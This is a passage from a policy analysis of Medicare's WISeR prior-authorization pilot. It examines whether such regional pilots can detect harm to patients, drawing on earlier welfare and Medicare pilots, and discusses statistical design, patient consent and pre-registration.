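| Couples without children | No significant effect |
| Couples with children | 0.254 better |

The estimated harm to those who lost their jobs was about as large as the gap between single adults and the study average between 2009 and 2019, when single adults scored 0.079 standard deviations lower. Making one claim instead of several seems to have helped people, but for single adults and lone parents, lower income, trouble paying bills and the job-search rules outweighed that benefit, while in couples the partner could work more hours.

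The good result for couples with children is the least certain, because nearly all areas opened the new benefit to them at the same time. The economists therefore had almost no areas still on the old system to compare with. But a reform may help some households and harm others, which is a good reason to distrust a single average. Wickham and colleagues had looked for differences by age, sex and education and found none.

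### Dilution in a survey of 245,658 people

The most recent of these studies is also the closest to an ordinary regional comparison. In *Impacts of the Universal Credit welfare reform on well-being*, Baxter, Tindall and colleagues (2026) compared life satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, in areas that had the new benefit and areas still waiting for it. They used 245,658 survey responses from low-income households and one of the newer methods for handling staggered start dates, and they published their protocol and analysis plan in advance.

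The average rating was about 0.1 points higher after the rollout than before it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown an improvement. But life satisfaction had been rising anyway. Compared with areas still waiting, it fell by 0.062 points, which looks trivial. Only 9.4 percent of the people surveyed in the areas that had switched reported receiving Universal Credit, however, and if they bore the whole effect, it was

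0.062 ÷ 0.094 ≈ 0.66 points each.

That is nearly three times the fall that Baxter and colleagues estimate for the average person when the Covid pandemic began.

The estimate of 0.66 points per claimant depends heavily on the 9.4 percent of people who reported claiming. People often fail to mention benefits in surveys, and if only half of claimants reported theirs, the true share was 18.8 percent and the effect was 0.33 points each. The reform may also have affected people who were not claiming, including those it discouraged from applying. An analysis restricted to people who reported some benefit gave 0.54 points, which is close to the original estimate.

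Even this enormous sample was barely large enough to detect the effect. The standard error was about 0.017 points, so the smallest change the study could reliably detect was about 0.048 points, or half a point per claimant. The study would probably have missed a milder harm. It also provides little evidence on whether the harm lasted, because the estimates become erratic after the first two years, when few areas had been observed for long enough and fewer were still waiting for the rollout.

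Death records would almost certainly not have revealed the harm. If one in a thousand of the 63,674 additional people in distress had died because of it, that would be 64 deaths over nearly six years, in a country where about 600,000 people die every year. Wickham and colleagues found no significant effect on physical health or on whether people found work. The government's plan for evaluating the reform covered only employment and similar outcomes, so even if carried out perfectly, it could have missed the distress.

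The surveys were useful evidence because people had answered the same questions for years before the reform reached them. They were also general household surveys, so people were less likely to exaggerate their unhappiness in protest than they might have been if asked how Universal Credit made them feel.

### What carries over to AI gatekeepers

Neither system used anything like today's AI. Indiana had call centers, scanned documents and a computerized queue, and Universal Credit put claims online. The size of the losses in Indiana therefore doesn't predict how large they would be if AI controlled access to benefits. Modern software can read a scanned payslip in seconds and might have prevented the backlog that led many families to lose their benefits, but it could also refuse people much faster than IBM's staff did.

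Doctors in the WISeR states would recognize many of these faults, though. Indiana's notices left out the reason for a refusal, and early in 2026 CMS complained of blank or incomplete decision letters in Washington State. Indiana denied applications over a single missing document, and WISeR's companies can dismiss a request for invalid details without considering whether the patient needs the treatment. These failures come from the process around the decision, so better decision software would not necessarily fix them.

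Indiana's results also suggest watching patients who need repeated approvals, because the benefits that needed frequent renewal suffered most there. A WISeR approval lasts only 120 days, so someone who needs a steroid injection every few months may have to go through the process several times a year, with a new chance of an error each time. Someone having a single knee operation goes through it once. WISeR patients have an advantage over Indiana's cash-aid families, because a clinic that wants to be paid files the request for them. But the fall in injections that Neprash and Barnett measured shows that a clinic's help does not always get patients through the process.

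## How the CMS Innovation Center judges its pilots

Indiana stopped its rollout when the failures became too obvious to ignore, whereas Medicare's Innovation Center has a legal test for its pilots. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which created the Center, sets out when officials must change or end a pilot and when they may expand it nationwide.

### The test in the statute

The health secretary may waive many of Medicare's ordinary rules to run a test. CMS relies on this power for WISeR because other provisions could limit prior authorization for doctors' services and medical equipment. The statute also requires the secretary to evaluate every pilot's effects on spending and the quality of care, including outcomes for individual patients, and to publish the results "in a timely fashion".

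Once a pilot is running, the secretary must modify or end it unless officials expect it to improve care without raising spending, cut spending without lowering quality, or improve both. Extending it nationwide has three conditions:

1. The secretary expects the extension to cut spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without adding to spending.
2. The Chief Actuary of CMS, who is responsible for its financial projections, certifies that the extension would not increase net spending.
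3. The secretary determines that the extension would not deny or limit coverage or benefits.

The Chief Actuary provides a second opinion on spending. Nobody has the same duty for quality or coverage, and the statute does not specify how strong the evidence on either must be. Courts cannot review the choice of pilots or places, or the decision to expand. A patient who thinks the secretary misread an evaluation can only try to persuade the secretary or Congress.

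CMS presents prior authorization as a way of enforcing existing rules. On that view, it can meet the third condition even though its purpose is to stop Medicare paying for some things, because a refused ambulance ride was never a covered benefit. This holds only if the reviewers apply the rules correctly. Asher and colleagues did not include the correctness of refusals in their research questions for the ambulance pilot, and an average death rate can't show whether the refusals were right.

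Patients who live longer cost Medicare more, which complicates the spending condition. Patrick Conway, then a senior CMS official, told the Chief Actuary in a memo that the agency would not count the cost of longer lives against a pilot. By the same principle, if a gatekeeper shortened lives, the resulting savings should not count in the gatekeeper's favor.

CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, last updated in September 2024, lists four models as certified by the Chief Actuary. Only the ambulance pilot tested prior authorization.

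### Who evaluates, and what they publish

CMS hires research companies such as Mathematica to evaluate its pilots. Mathematica's reports carry a note that the views are the authors' own, but CMS decides what to pay for. It ended the ambulance evaluation with data from 2019 because, according to Asher and colleagues, it had "adequate evidence to support an expansion decision". Stopping there is sensible if the only question is whether to expand, but it is too early to catch a harm that builds up slowly.

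The law requires CMS to publish an evaluation's results but not its design. Before a pilot starts, CMS mostly publishes a description of the pilot itself. CMS announced WISeR in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, six months before the pilot began. It announced the ambulance pilot 17 days before the start, and doctors in the first three states told the evaluators they had received little or no warning.

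CMS considered statistical power when it designed WISeR. It wanted services common enough to ensure "adequate power", but did not say whether that meant enough to detect a fall in injections or a rise in deaths.

A baseline survey of patients would also have been easier for the Center than for most agencies. Federal agencies normally need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they survey the public, but section 1115A exempts the Center's tests and evaluations. The main obstacle was that CMS hired the evaluator so close to the launch.

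### How the ambulance pilot went national

The dates below come from CMS's *Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport (RSNAT) Prior Authorization Model Process and Requirements* and *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | The pilot starts in three states |
| April 2015 | Congress orders a second wave and sets terms for national expansion |
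| January 2016 | The second wave starts |
| April 2016 | CMS publishes spending figures for the first year |
| February 2018 | CMS publishes the first evaluation report |
| March 2018 | The Chief Actuary certifies that expansion would cut spending |
| May 2019 | The secretary finds that the pilot meets the conditions on quality and coverage |
| September 2020 | CMS publishes the second evaluation report and announces the expansion |
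| May 2021 | CMS publishes the final evaluation report |
| December 2021 to August 2022 | The remaining states join in five phases |

Congress intervened with a 2015 law four months after the pilot began, long before anyone could have known how patients had fared. Section 1115A allows the secretary to expand a successful pilot, but the 2015 law required the secretary to expand this one, from 2017 onward, if it met the three conditions.

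When the secretary ruled on quality in May 2019, CMS had published only one evaluation report, 15 months earlier. Officials may have seen drafts of later work, but the public had only that report to check the decision against. The final report, which contains the figures on deaths and emergency dialysis discussed earlier, came out eight months after CMS announced the expansion.

The official description of the evidence also became firmer over time, moving from not finding harm to saying there was none. By CMS's account, the 2018 report did not find "clear, quantitative impacts" on quality or access. CMS (2020) then announced that the pilot had saved about $650 million "while preserving quality of care", and Healthcare Dive reported that the agency's administrator, Seema Verma, called it a "resounding success". The 2025 request for applications for WISeR said that the pilot had "no adverse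 effect". The evaluators are partly to blame, since their final summary says that the results "suggest" there were no adverse effects before it discusses the worries of patients and staff.

Researchers could have learned more from the national expansion, which had five start dates over eight months and reached states where use of the rides was closer to normal. They could have compared the states that joined in December 2021 with those that joined in August 2022. Eight months is too short to study deaths, and the pandemic would have complicated the comparison, but missed dialysis sessions should show up within weeks. CMS's page on the program links to three evaluation reports on the original states and to later statistics, but not to any evaluation of the new states.

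### The oxygen therapy pilot

Hyperbaric oxygen therapy exposes a patient to pure oxygen under high pressure, which can help wounds heal. CMS tested prior authorization for it in Michigan, Illinois and New Jersey from 2015 until February 2018. Asher, Contreary and colleagues (2018), in *Interim Report for the Evaluation of Medicare Prior Authorization Model*, found that spending on the therapy had fallen by nearly 40 percent relative to comparison states.

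Earlier results from the hyperbaric oxygen therapy pilot showed statistically significant drops in emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. It is much more likely that trends in the pilot and comparison states were diverging for other reasons than that requiring prior authorization for a wound treatment saved lives. CMS's *Prior Authorization Model for Non-Emergent Hyperbaric Oxygen (HBO) Therapy* summarizes the final results, in which the effects on hospital stays and deaths had disappeared. The same kind of divergence could also hide a real rise in deaths.

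The final results did contain one small warning sign, a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of an emergency visit for a diabetic leg or foot wound. Only 5.5 percent of the people studied ever received the therapy, and the pilot cut spending on it by 32.2 percent. Suppose that it took the therapy away from about a third of the people who would have had it, or 1.8 percent of the total, and that they account for the whole rise. Then

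0.03 ÷ 0.018 ≈ 1.7 percentage points,

or about one extra emergency visit for every 60 people who lost the therapy. This is only a rough figure, and the rise may be chance, but a change that CMS reasonably called small for the whole group could matter to the patients who went without.

CMS let the pilot end on schedule because it believed it could achieve similar savings in other ways. No law like the 2015 ambulance law required CMS to extend it. Spending on the therapy fell, but total Medicare spending on the people studied did not change significantly, which also weakened the case for expansion.

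### Why savings are easier to prove than harm

Dilution affects measures of spending as well as health. Spending on the oxygen therapy fell by a third, but the therapy was such a small part of these patients' total costs that the drop could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. Medicare could still measure the savings because it had every bill for the therapy. Harm from a refusal is not billed separately, so evaluators have to look for it in totals, where the savings on oxygen therapy did not show up either.

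Evidence of savings also appears sooner than evidence of health effects. CMS published spending figures for the ambulance pilot 16 months after it began, and the first evaluation of patients' health came 22 months later.

Under the legal test, a pilot like WISeR would qualify for expansion by cutting spending without reducing quality, so officials need evidence of savings but only an absence of evidence of harm. A noisy study makes savings harder to prove and the quality condition easier to meet. When savings are as large as they were for ambulance rides, even a noisy study will detect them, so a weak study of patients' health does not hurt the pilot's chances of expansion. This can happen without bad intentions if officials treat "no significant difference" as meaning no harm, as people usually do. Officials could remove the advantage by setting the largest acceptable decline in quality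 in advance and requiring the study to rule out anything worse.

### The case for deciding anyway

The Center can reply that no study will rule out a small rise in deaths, and that patients and taxpayers need decisions without that certainty. Mathematica estimates that the ambulance pilot saved about $1 billion in total Medicare costs from 2015 to 2019 and cost less than $40 million a year to run, a saving of at least five dollars for every dollar spent. Waiting for better evidence meant continuing to pay for rides that patients did not need.

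Keeping the existing rules can also hurt patients. CMS cites a study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 early deaths among Medicare members. The estimate isn't specific to WISeR's services, but it is evidence that the old system wasn't safe. Requiring proof of harmlessness only from reforms would allow a lot of bad medicine to continue.

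The Center also monitors pilots as they run, rather than relying only on the final evaluation, and can remove a company that performs badly. Its letters to the WISeR companies in early 2026 show that monitoring can find backlogs within weeks, which no regional comparison could do. Monitoring works less well for patients whose doctors never send a request.

Interviews and surveys fill some of the gaps. Staff at oxygen therapy clinics said that few patients were refused outright for being ineligible, but that a substantial number were refused at first and then approved after a delay. The patients the evaluators interviewed reported no ill effects, but they had all been approved, and clinic staff had helped to recruit them.

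In the ambulance pilot, a large majority of the staff, doctors and patients whom the evaluators consulted thought the program could harm some vulnerable people. The statute does not specify how much weight to give such concerns when claims data show no change, and the secretary found that the pilot met the quality condition. CMS later shortened the time allowed for ambulance decisions from ten business days to seven calendar days, starting in January 2025. It also removed urgent reviews, on the grounds that scheduled rides are never urgent.

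### Choosing regions by lot

The evaluators of the oxygen pilot regretted that CMS had picked states with high use, because this ruled out random assignment and made their conclusions about cause and effect "less definitive". Medicare used a stronger design for the Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement model, which began in April 2016 in randomly chosen metropolitan areas. Hospitals there had to take part, and they earned a bonus or paid a penalty depending on what Medicare spent on each hip or knee replacement, up to 90 days after the patient went home.

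*Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared 75 of these areas with 121 control areas. It covered 280,161 operations at 803 hospitals in the pilot areas and 377,278 at 962 hospitals in the control areas. Spending fell by $812 per operation, or 3.1 percent, relative to the control areas. The researchers found no significant change in complications or in the share of operations on high-risk patients, which might have fallen if hospitals had started turning away patients likely to be expensive.

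This design solves several of WISeR's problems at once. Random choice means that the pilot areas had no systematic reason to be on a different path from the others, so the parallel trends assumption rests on the lottery instead of on an argument about history. Everyone in the study had the operation, so there was little dilution. And there were many more regions. In the earlier example, where each region's average wait drifted by about 2 days a year, six pilot states and 44 others gave an error margin of about 1.7 days. With 75 areas and 121 others, the standard error would be

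2 × √(1/75 + 1/121) ≈ 0.3 days,

and the margin about 0.6 days. Metropolitan areas are smaller than states, so their averages probably fluctuate more, but even if they drifted twice as much the margin would be only about 1.2 days.

As with Oregon's Medicaid lottery, a finding of "no significant change" does not prove safety, even with random selection. Ateev Mehrotra, the study's senior author, nonetheless told the Harvard Chan School that "we need more rigorous experiments such as this one".

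In March 2018, the government made the CJR program partly voluntary, according to AJMC's *CJR Program Moderately Decreased Spending Without Increasing Complications*. Some of the hospitals still in it after that were there by choice, so a comparison with the control areas would no longer be randomized.

Evaluators can preserve the randomized design by still comparing all the areas selected by lottery with all the control areas, even if some hospitals left. Suppose half the operations were at hospitals that left, and these saved nothing, while the other half still saved $812 each. The average saving would be $406. That is a fair estimate of what the weakened program saved, but it understates what a fully mandatory one would have saved.

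### When participants choose themselves

Many of Medicare's payment experiments are voluntary from the start, which makes them much harder to interpret. Suppose half of all hospitals are already cutting their costs by $1,000 per operation, and these hospitals sign up for a program that rewards lower spending. Even if the program has no effect, it will appear to save $1,000 per operation when the volunteers are compared with the other hospitals.

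Earlier evaluations of voluntary programs like the joint replacement model had found savings, but nobody could tell how much of the savings came from the kind of hospital that volunteers. The randomized program helped answer that question. AJMC quotes Barnett and colleagues as concluding that changes seen in voluntary programs "may be echoed in mandatory programs".

Doctors and clinics cannot opt out of review under WISeR, but the companies applied to take part, and CMS selected them. The results from the first six might not carry over to a national program that had to recruit many more companies, or less capable ones.

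CMS could have used a lottery for WISeR too. It originally planned to assign one company to each claims region, and each company could have reviewed requests only from randomly drawn metropolitan areas in its region, without connecting to any more claims processors. But patients can cross a metropolitan boundary more easily than a state line, and the processors would have had to sort claims by the clinic's location within each state. A simpler option was to draw six states at random from all those that met CMS's criteria. The margins of error would still have been wide, but the placebo test would have given a true probability.

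## Whether people may be enrolled without consent

Choosing the WISeR states by lottery would have been fairer, but patients in the chosen states would still have had no say. CMS calls participation voluntary, which is true for the companies that review requests but not for patients. In its request for applications, CMS wrote that people in traditional Medicare who seek a listed service in a pilot state "will be subject to" the approval process.

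Consent could mean agreeing to any of four things here, and a person might accept some of them and object to others.

| What a patient might agree to | Can a patient in a pilot state decline? |
|---|---|
| Living under the approval requirement | Only by paying privately, having the treatment in another state or leaving traditional Medicare |
| Having AI used on the request | No. If the doctor skips the request, the company reviews the bill, and CMS tells it to use its technology for that too |
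| Being part of a test | No |
| Having their records analyzed | No |

The case for letting patients choose is weakest when the choice is whether to share their records. Evaluators need complete records to find harm, and the patients most likely to withhold theirs may be the ones the pilot treated worst. CMS also treats the companies as its "business associates" under the federal health privacy law, so they may use records only as their agreements with CMS allow.

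The use of AI would be the easiest part to make optional, since every company must already have clinicians who can review a request. CMS requires the companies to accept requests by fax and mail, but a faxed request can still go through the same software.

### What patients can do and what they learn

After a refusal, only the provider can resubmit the request, ask to speak to a clinician at the company or ask for a faster review. According to CMS, patients can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. Before the treatment, the provider must warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. A patient who wants to appeal therefore has to risk paying the full cost of the treatment.

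Generations' *New CMS WISeR Model Revives Concerns of Prior Authorization and Artificial Intelligence* asked whether private Medicare Advantage plans' rules on disclosure and appeals would apply to WISeR. Members of those plans can appeal before treatment, but CMS says the plans' rules on the timing of appeals do not apply to WISeR.

Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that older people have difficulty using their options. Many can't afford to pay privately, the paperwork can require a college reading level, and small rural practices have few staff to help with it. Some patients planned to seek treatment in another state, which is only practical for people who can travel.

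Joining a private plan would not help most people avoid prior authorization, since nearly all members of those plans face it too. The move can also be hard to reverse. People in traditional Medicare often buy extra insurance, called Medigap, for costs that Medicare doesn't cover. KFF's *5 Questions About the Idea of Default Enrollment into Medicare Advantage Plans* describes a 12-month trial period in which people who try a private plan and return to traditional Medicare can buy Medigap without penalties for existing illnesses. After that, insurers in most states can refuse them or charge more.

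Patients learn little about the pilot unless they look for it. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that launched WISeR, CMS promised to educate patients through public forums, web pages and materials from the claims processors, but did not promise to write to them. Patients should get a copy of each decision letter, and a refusal must come with a detailed explanation and instructions for resubmitting. CMS's list of required contents does not include the use of AI, the patient's inclusion in a test, or the company's financial interest in the refusal. In Arizona, as Hanson reported, CMS found in February that patients had not received these letters.

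### The research exemption and its history

The Common Rule, the US government's main rule on research with human subjects, normally requires an independent ethics board to review a study and researchers to obtain consent. One of its exemptions, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(5), covers federal projects that study public benefit or service programs, including changes to how people obtain benefits and how the government pays for services. The exemption expressly covers waivers under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, the section CMS used for WISeR, so the pilot almost certainly qualifies.

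An agency that uses the exemption must put the project on a public list before the research begins, but it does not have to tell the people affected. CMS's launch notice gave far more detail about WISeR than the list requires. However, the only research-related exemption CMS mentioned there was the one exempting its tests from the Paperwork Reduction Act.

The exemption grew out of lawsuits over welfare and Medicaid in the 1970s. New York had tried new work requirements for welfare recipients in selected districts, and recipients there argued that it was unfair to treat them differently from people elsewhere in the state. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), reasoning that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide.

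Three years later, Medicaid patients in Georgia challenged a test that charged them small fees for care. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), a federal district court found that the health department's own rules on human research applied, so a review board had to consider whether the fees put patients at risk. The department responded by interpreting its rules more narrowly, and in 1983 it added an exemption for such projects. The government added the public list and the reference to section 1115A when it revised the Common Rule in 2017.

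The two rulings are compatible, because a government may treat regions differently to learn something, and someone independent should still check the risk to the people involved. The exemption kept the freedom that *Aguayo* allowed but removed the check that *Crane* required. The officials who review a pilot are often the ones who want to run it, which weakens the argument supporters can make that accountable officials already review these projects. Supporters can also argue that an ethics board should not be able to veto public policy.

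Another law bars the health department from funding an experimental project without participants' written consent if the secretary or a court finds that it endangers their physical, mental or emotional well-being. In *Beno v. Shalala* (1994), a federal appeals court declined to apply this law to a California test of lower welfare payments, but sent the project back to the secretary, who had not properly considered objections. Refusing someone medical treatment is closer to a physical danger than reducing a welfare check. CMS would reply that WISeR refuses only care that Medicare never covered.

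### The notice that CMS did not send to Congress

Elected representatives can also consent on people's behalf. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. CMS did not send WISeR to Congress. Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether it should have, and in May 2026 GAO concluded that it should have.

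According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the health department argued that the launch notice was only guidance. GAO had rejected the same defense in 2012, when the department invited states to test changes to their welfare programs. The department also argued that its voluntary models don't affect the rights of anyone who has not chosen to join. GAO answered that providers' participation is "largely involuntary", because they must either request approval in advance or let a company review the claim before payment. Previously, fewer than 1 percent of claims went through manual review.

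GAO then considered whether the change substantially affects people outside the government. WISeR does not change the coverage rules, but it hands decisions to companies that use new technology and earn money by reducing spending. GAO found that this could change the outcome of claims, and so affects the rights of providers and patients. GAO did not find that the pilot had harmed anyone. It has to judge a rule by its potential effects because agencies are supposed to submit rules before those effects occur.

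GAO cannot stop a program, and the Act's text bars courts from reviewing an agency's failure to submit a rule. The decision did make a vote possible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*, Congress treats the printing of a GAO opinion in its official record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Senator Wyden asked the Senate to print this one, and it appears in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Government Accountability Office Opinion Letter*. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, joined other organizations in urging lawmakers to nullify the pilot, partly because of its "opacity". The Senate then narrowly voted against taking up the repeal.

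That vote gives WISeR somewhat more democratic backing than it had in January, but it is a poor substitute for patients' consent. Senators were deciding whether to consider repealing a program that had already been running for six months, and only 12 of the 100 senators represent the six pilot states.

### The argument for going ahead

A defender of WISeR can accept all of this and still argue that patients' individual consent is unnecessary:

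1. The government may change Medicare's rules for everyone without asking each patient.
2. Trying a change in a few states is no worse for anyone than introducing it everywhere.
3. Letting individuals opt out would spoil the evidence.
4. The public gains from finding out whether the change works.

MacKay and Chakrabarti argue in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent* (2019) that a legitimate government does not need people's consent to test policies that it has the right to impose on them. This seems right as a general principle. Nobody consents individually to a tax rate, and it would be strange if the government needed more permission to try a tax in one state than to introduce it in all fifty.

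The principle fits Congress better than it fits CMS. To run WISeR, CMS waived legal limits on prior authorization, using a power that exists "solely for purposes of" testing models. CMS may have been able to impose some of WISeR without the waiver, since it said only that the limits "could be construed" to apply. But where it needed the waiver, CMS could impose the rule on these patients only because it was a test, so it can't argue that the test needs no special justification because it could have imposed the rule anyway.

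CMS's better defense is that WISeR only enforces existing coverage rules. But patients lose something Medicare promised them when a company wrongly refuses them, or when they wait seven weeks for an approval, as Michael Edgerly did.

### Six states instead of fifty

If the alternative is a full rollout, a regional test is no worse. WISeR covers about a fifth of the people in traditional Medicare, so a nationwide launch would have exposed about five times as many to the backlogs and missing letters of early 2026. If the alternative was to keep the old system, patients in the six states bear a risk they would not otherwise have faced, and people in the other 44 get much of the benefit of what is learned.

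*Aguayo* settles that enrolling people without consent in a regional pilot is generally constitutional, but that is a lower standard than fairness. CMS chose the states partly because they suited a comparison, and among those that met its criteria, it favored the ones with the highest past spending. These are mostly sensible ways to choose states for a study, but they mean that some patients face the new rule partly because their state is convenient to study. This is the main reason to think that people in a pilot are owed more than people under an ordinary policy.

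In cluster trials, which are similar to regional pilots, researchers assign whole groups, such as hospitals or towns, to a treatment. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) states that researchers need participants' consent unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may waive it if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. A local leader's permission does not replace the consent of the people in the group.

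WISeR is not randomized, so the statement does not strictly apply, but it makes no difference to patients how CMS chose their state. The pilot would probably pass the feasibility test. Risk is harder to judge. The Common Rule defines minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine examinations, and weeks of severe pain seem to exceed that. But more than half of Medicare's members already face prior authorization in private plans. A committee might reasonably decide that needing prior approval is an ordinary risk, and that the combination of new software, new companies and payment for refusals is not.

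Evidence also suggests that people distrust experiments more than they should. *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director would print it on doctors' badges, and others that it would hang on the wall. A third group read that the director would assign patients at random to one version or the other and see which worked better. People often found the test inappropriate even though they accepted both versions of the checklist.

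If officials fear that reaction, they may introduce a policy everywhere without testing it, and nobody will find out whether it did harm. So critics should be careful about objecting to WISeR simply because it is an experiment. The finding does little to defend WISeR itself, though, because many people object to one of the two policies WISeR compares. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst option within them. On that account, people would object to WISeR's gatekeeper, and testing it more carefully would not remove the objection.

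### What opting out does to the estimate

Letting people opt out weakens the evidence less than opponents of opt-outs suggest, provided that evaluators count all residents of each region, including those who opt out. Suppose a fifth of the patients in each region are frail, and half of the frail patients and a tenth of the others visit an emergency room in a year. All the frail patients in the pilot region opt out. Among those who stay in, the gatekeeper raises the share who visit an emergency room from 10 to 14 percent.

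| Share with an emergency visit | Frail patients (20%) | Other patients (80%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison region | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Pilot region | 50% (opted out) | 14% | 21.2% |

An evaluator who counts only the patients who stayed in the pilot would compare 14 percent with 18 percent and report that the gatekeeper reduced emergency visits by 4 points. This is badly wrong because the sickest patients have left the group. Comparing everyone living in the pilot region with everyone living in the comparison region gives 21.2 − 18 = 3.2 points of harm. Dividing that by the 80 percent who stayed in gives the true effect on them, 4 points of harm. The evaluator can do this without knowing who was frail.

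Opt-outs dilute the measured effect. If a fifth of patients opt out, the effect shrinks to 80 percent of its size while chance variation stays about the same, so the study needs 1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as much data to detect it. It would need four times as much if half opted out, and a hundred times as much if nine in ten did. Extra patients would help little in a pilot with six states, since most of its uncertainty comes from having so few states. A pilot like WISeR could therefore tolerate a few opt-outs, but not many.

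The result can also mislead officials who use it to justify a compulsory program. Suppose the gatekeeper would have raised emergency visits among frail patients from 50 to 60 percent. Without an opt-out, the regional average would have been 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 14 = 23.2 percent, a rise of 5.2 points instead of 3.2. The opt-out protected the frail patients, but it also kept the harm they would have suffered out of the estimate. Officials could rely on the estimate of 3.2 points only if the national program let the same people opt out.

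Medicare uses prior authorization partly to stop clinics that bill for useless treatment. The strongest reason against letting patients opt out of this requirement is that those clinics would be the first to give their patients opt-out forms. This reason does not apply to opting out of AI, because a clinician would still check the request against the same rules.

### What the public gains

The last step of the argument depends on the pilot producing useful knowledge. WISeR will certainly produce some, including how much an approval requirement reduces the use of services. It is much less likely to show whether patients needed the care they went without, or whether a few of them died because they did not get it.

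If a pilot can measure savings but not harm, the value of learning from it can't justify exposing people to that harm. The government might still justify the pilot as a policy by using existing evidence to show that the approval requirement is likely to do more good than harm. It could not answer critics by promising that the pilot will show whether it does. CMS can fairly reply that it also learns from monitoring and audits, which don't depend on regional comparisons.

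The companies' pay is hard to justify on any of these grounds. MacKay, in *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), proposes that a government should test a policy on people only if experts know it is better than the best proven alternative that is morally and practically attainable, or reasonably disagree about whether it is. Experts do disagree about prior authorization, with doctors' groups warning of delays and CMS pointing to unnecessary surgery and fraud. That disagreement may justify testing prior authorization, but paying the companies a share of the savings is harder to defend, because CMS could have paid them for the cost of their reviews, as it pays the claims processors.

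According to GAO, the American Medical Association warned CMS in July 2025 that paying reviewers according to the volume of refusals creates "a clear risk" to necessary care. CMS takes the money back after a successful appeal, but most patients will never reach that stage because they would have to get the treatment first. Paying for refusals may make reviewers more careful about waste without making them careless about patients, but it is difficult to see why patients should bear the risk of finding out when no part of the pilot uses a flat fee for comparison.

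None of the four steps gives a reason to keep patients uninformed. CMS writes the template letters or approves the companies' own versions, so it could add a few sentences explaining that the patient's state is part of a test, that software may have helped with the decision, and that the company may earn money from a refusal. The clinics already know this, so telling patients would hardly change the measured use of services. Some patients might give angrier answers in surveys about their experience, but evaluators could check for this by comparing the answers with medical records.

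## What to commit to before a pilot begins

People who have to take part in a pilot without being asked have a strong claim to a study that can detect harm to them. Whether a study can do so depends largely on choices that officials and evaluators make before the pilot starts. They can't go back afterwards to choose the pilot regions by lot, or to ask patients how much pain they were in the month before. Other choices, such as the main outcome, could wait until the data arrive, but by then the evaluators would know which choice makes the pilot look best.

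### Publishing the analysis in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a study's planned outcome measures, comparisons and analysis before anyone can see the results. Researchers set these out in a pre-analysis plan. They generally register the plan on a third-party website so that they can't quietly change it later, according to *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists.

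An evaluator of WISeR could examine, say, five outcomes for each of 13 services in six states, which makes 390 comparisons. If the pilot had no effect, about 20 of them would still be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance, roughly half showing harm and half showing benefit. CMS could publicize only the apparent benefits, and a critic could publicize only the apparent harms. A plan that named the main comparisons before the pilot began would prevent both.

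Economists have mostly used pre-registration for experiments. Burlig (2018), in *Improving transparency in observational social science research*, knew of only one published non-experimental economics study that had been credibly pre-registered, David Neumark's study of the October 1996 rise in the federal minimum wage. Neumark sent the journal *Industrial Relations* his equations, variable definitions and the groups of workers he would analyze separately before the survey data he needed came out in May 1997.

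In *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, Neumark and Yen did something similar for increases by American cities. They found a hint of job losses in California's cities. Nationally, they found some evidence of losses among teenagers, but not among young adults or high school dropouts. Without the plan, a reader might suspect them of searching for a group with losses.

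Burlig argues that researchers can credibly pre-register three kinds of non-experimental study: those for which they collect their own data, those about future events or data releases, and those that use confidential data. With confidential data, the application for access leaves a dated record, which shows whether researchers registered their plan before they had access. A regional pilot could fit all three, since a survey of patients' pain would be new data, officials know the start date months ahead, and Medicare claims are confidential.

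Medical researchers have related guidance in the TARGET statement, *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, which Cashin, Hansford and colleagues published in *JAMA* in September 2025. It gives a 21-item checklist for studies that use existing records to imitate a randomized trial. Researchers describe the trial they would have run, including who would be eligible, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start and end, and which outcomes would count. They then explain how each part corresponds to their data.

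For WISeR, this exercise would show that the plan has to start follow-up at the same point for everyone, as a real trial does by starting it when patients are assigned to a group. Suppose evaluators instead followed patients in the pilot states from the day a company approved their injection, and patients elsewhere from their first visit about back pain. The pilot patients would look healthier, because their group would exclude anyone who died or gave up while waiting for approval.

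The checklist is for studies that imitate trials of individual patients and adjust for differences between the patients, so it doesn't directly cover regional difference-in-differences studies. It also covers what researchers report afterward, including whether they registered the study, but doesn't require registration. Still, its description of a trial is a good starting point for a regional plan, with states randomly assigned instead of patients.

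### Objections to plans

The main objection is that nobody can check whether the researchers had already looked at the data. Burlig says researchers must prove they hadn't. Buying data leaves a receipt they can show, for example, but filling in an online form to download free data proves little. Mathematica would need stronger proof than most, because it works for CMS, which owns the claims. CMS could log who opened which data on which day, and publish the log with the plan.

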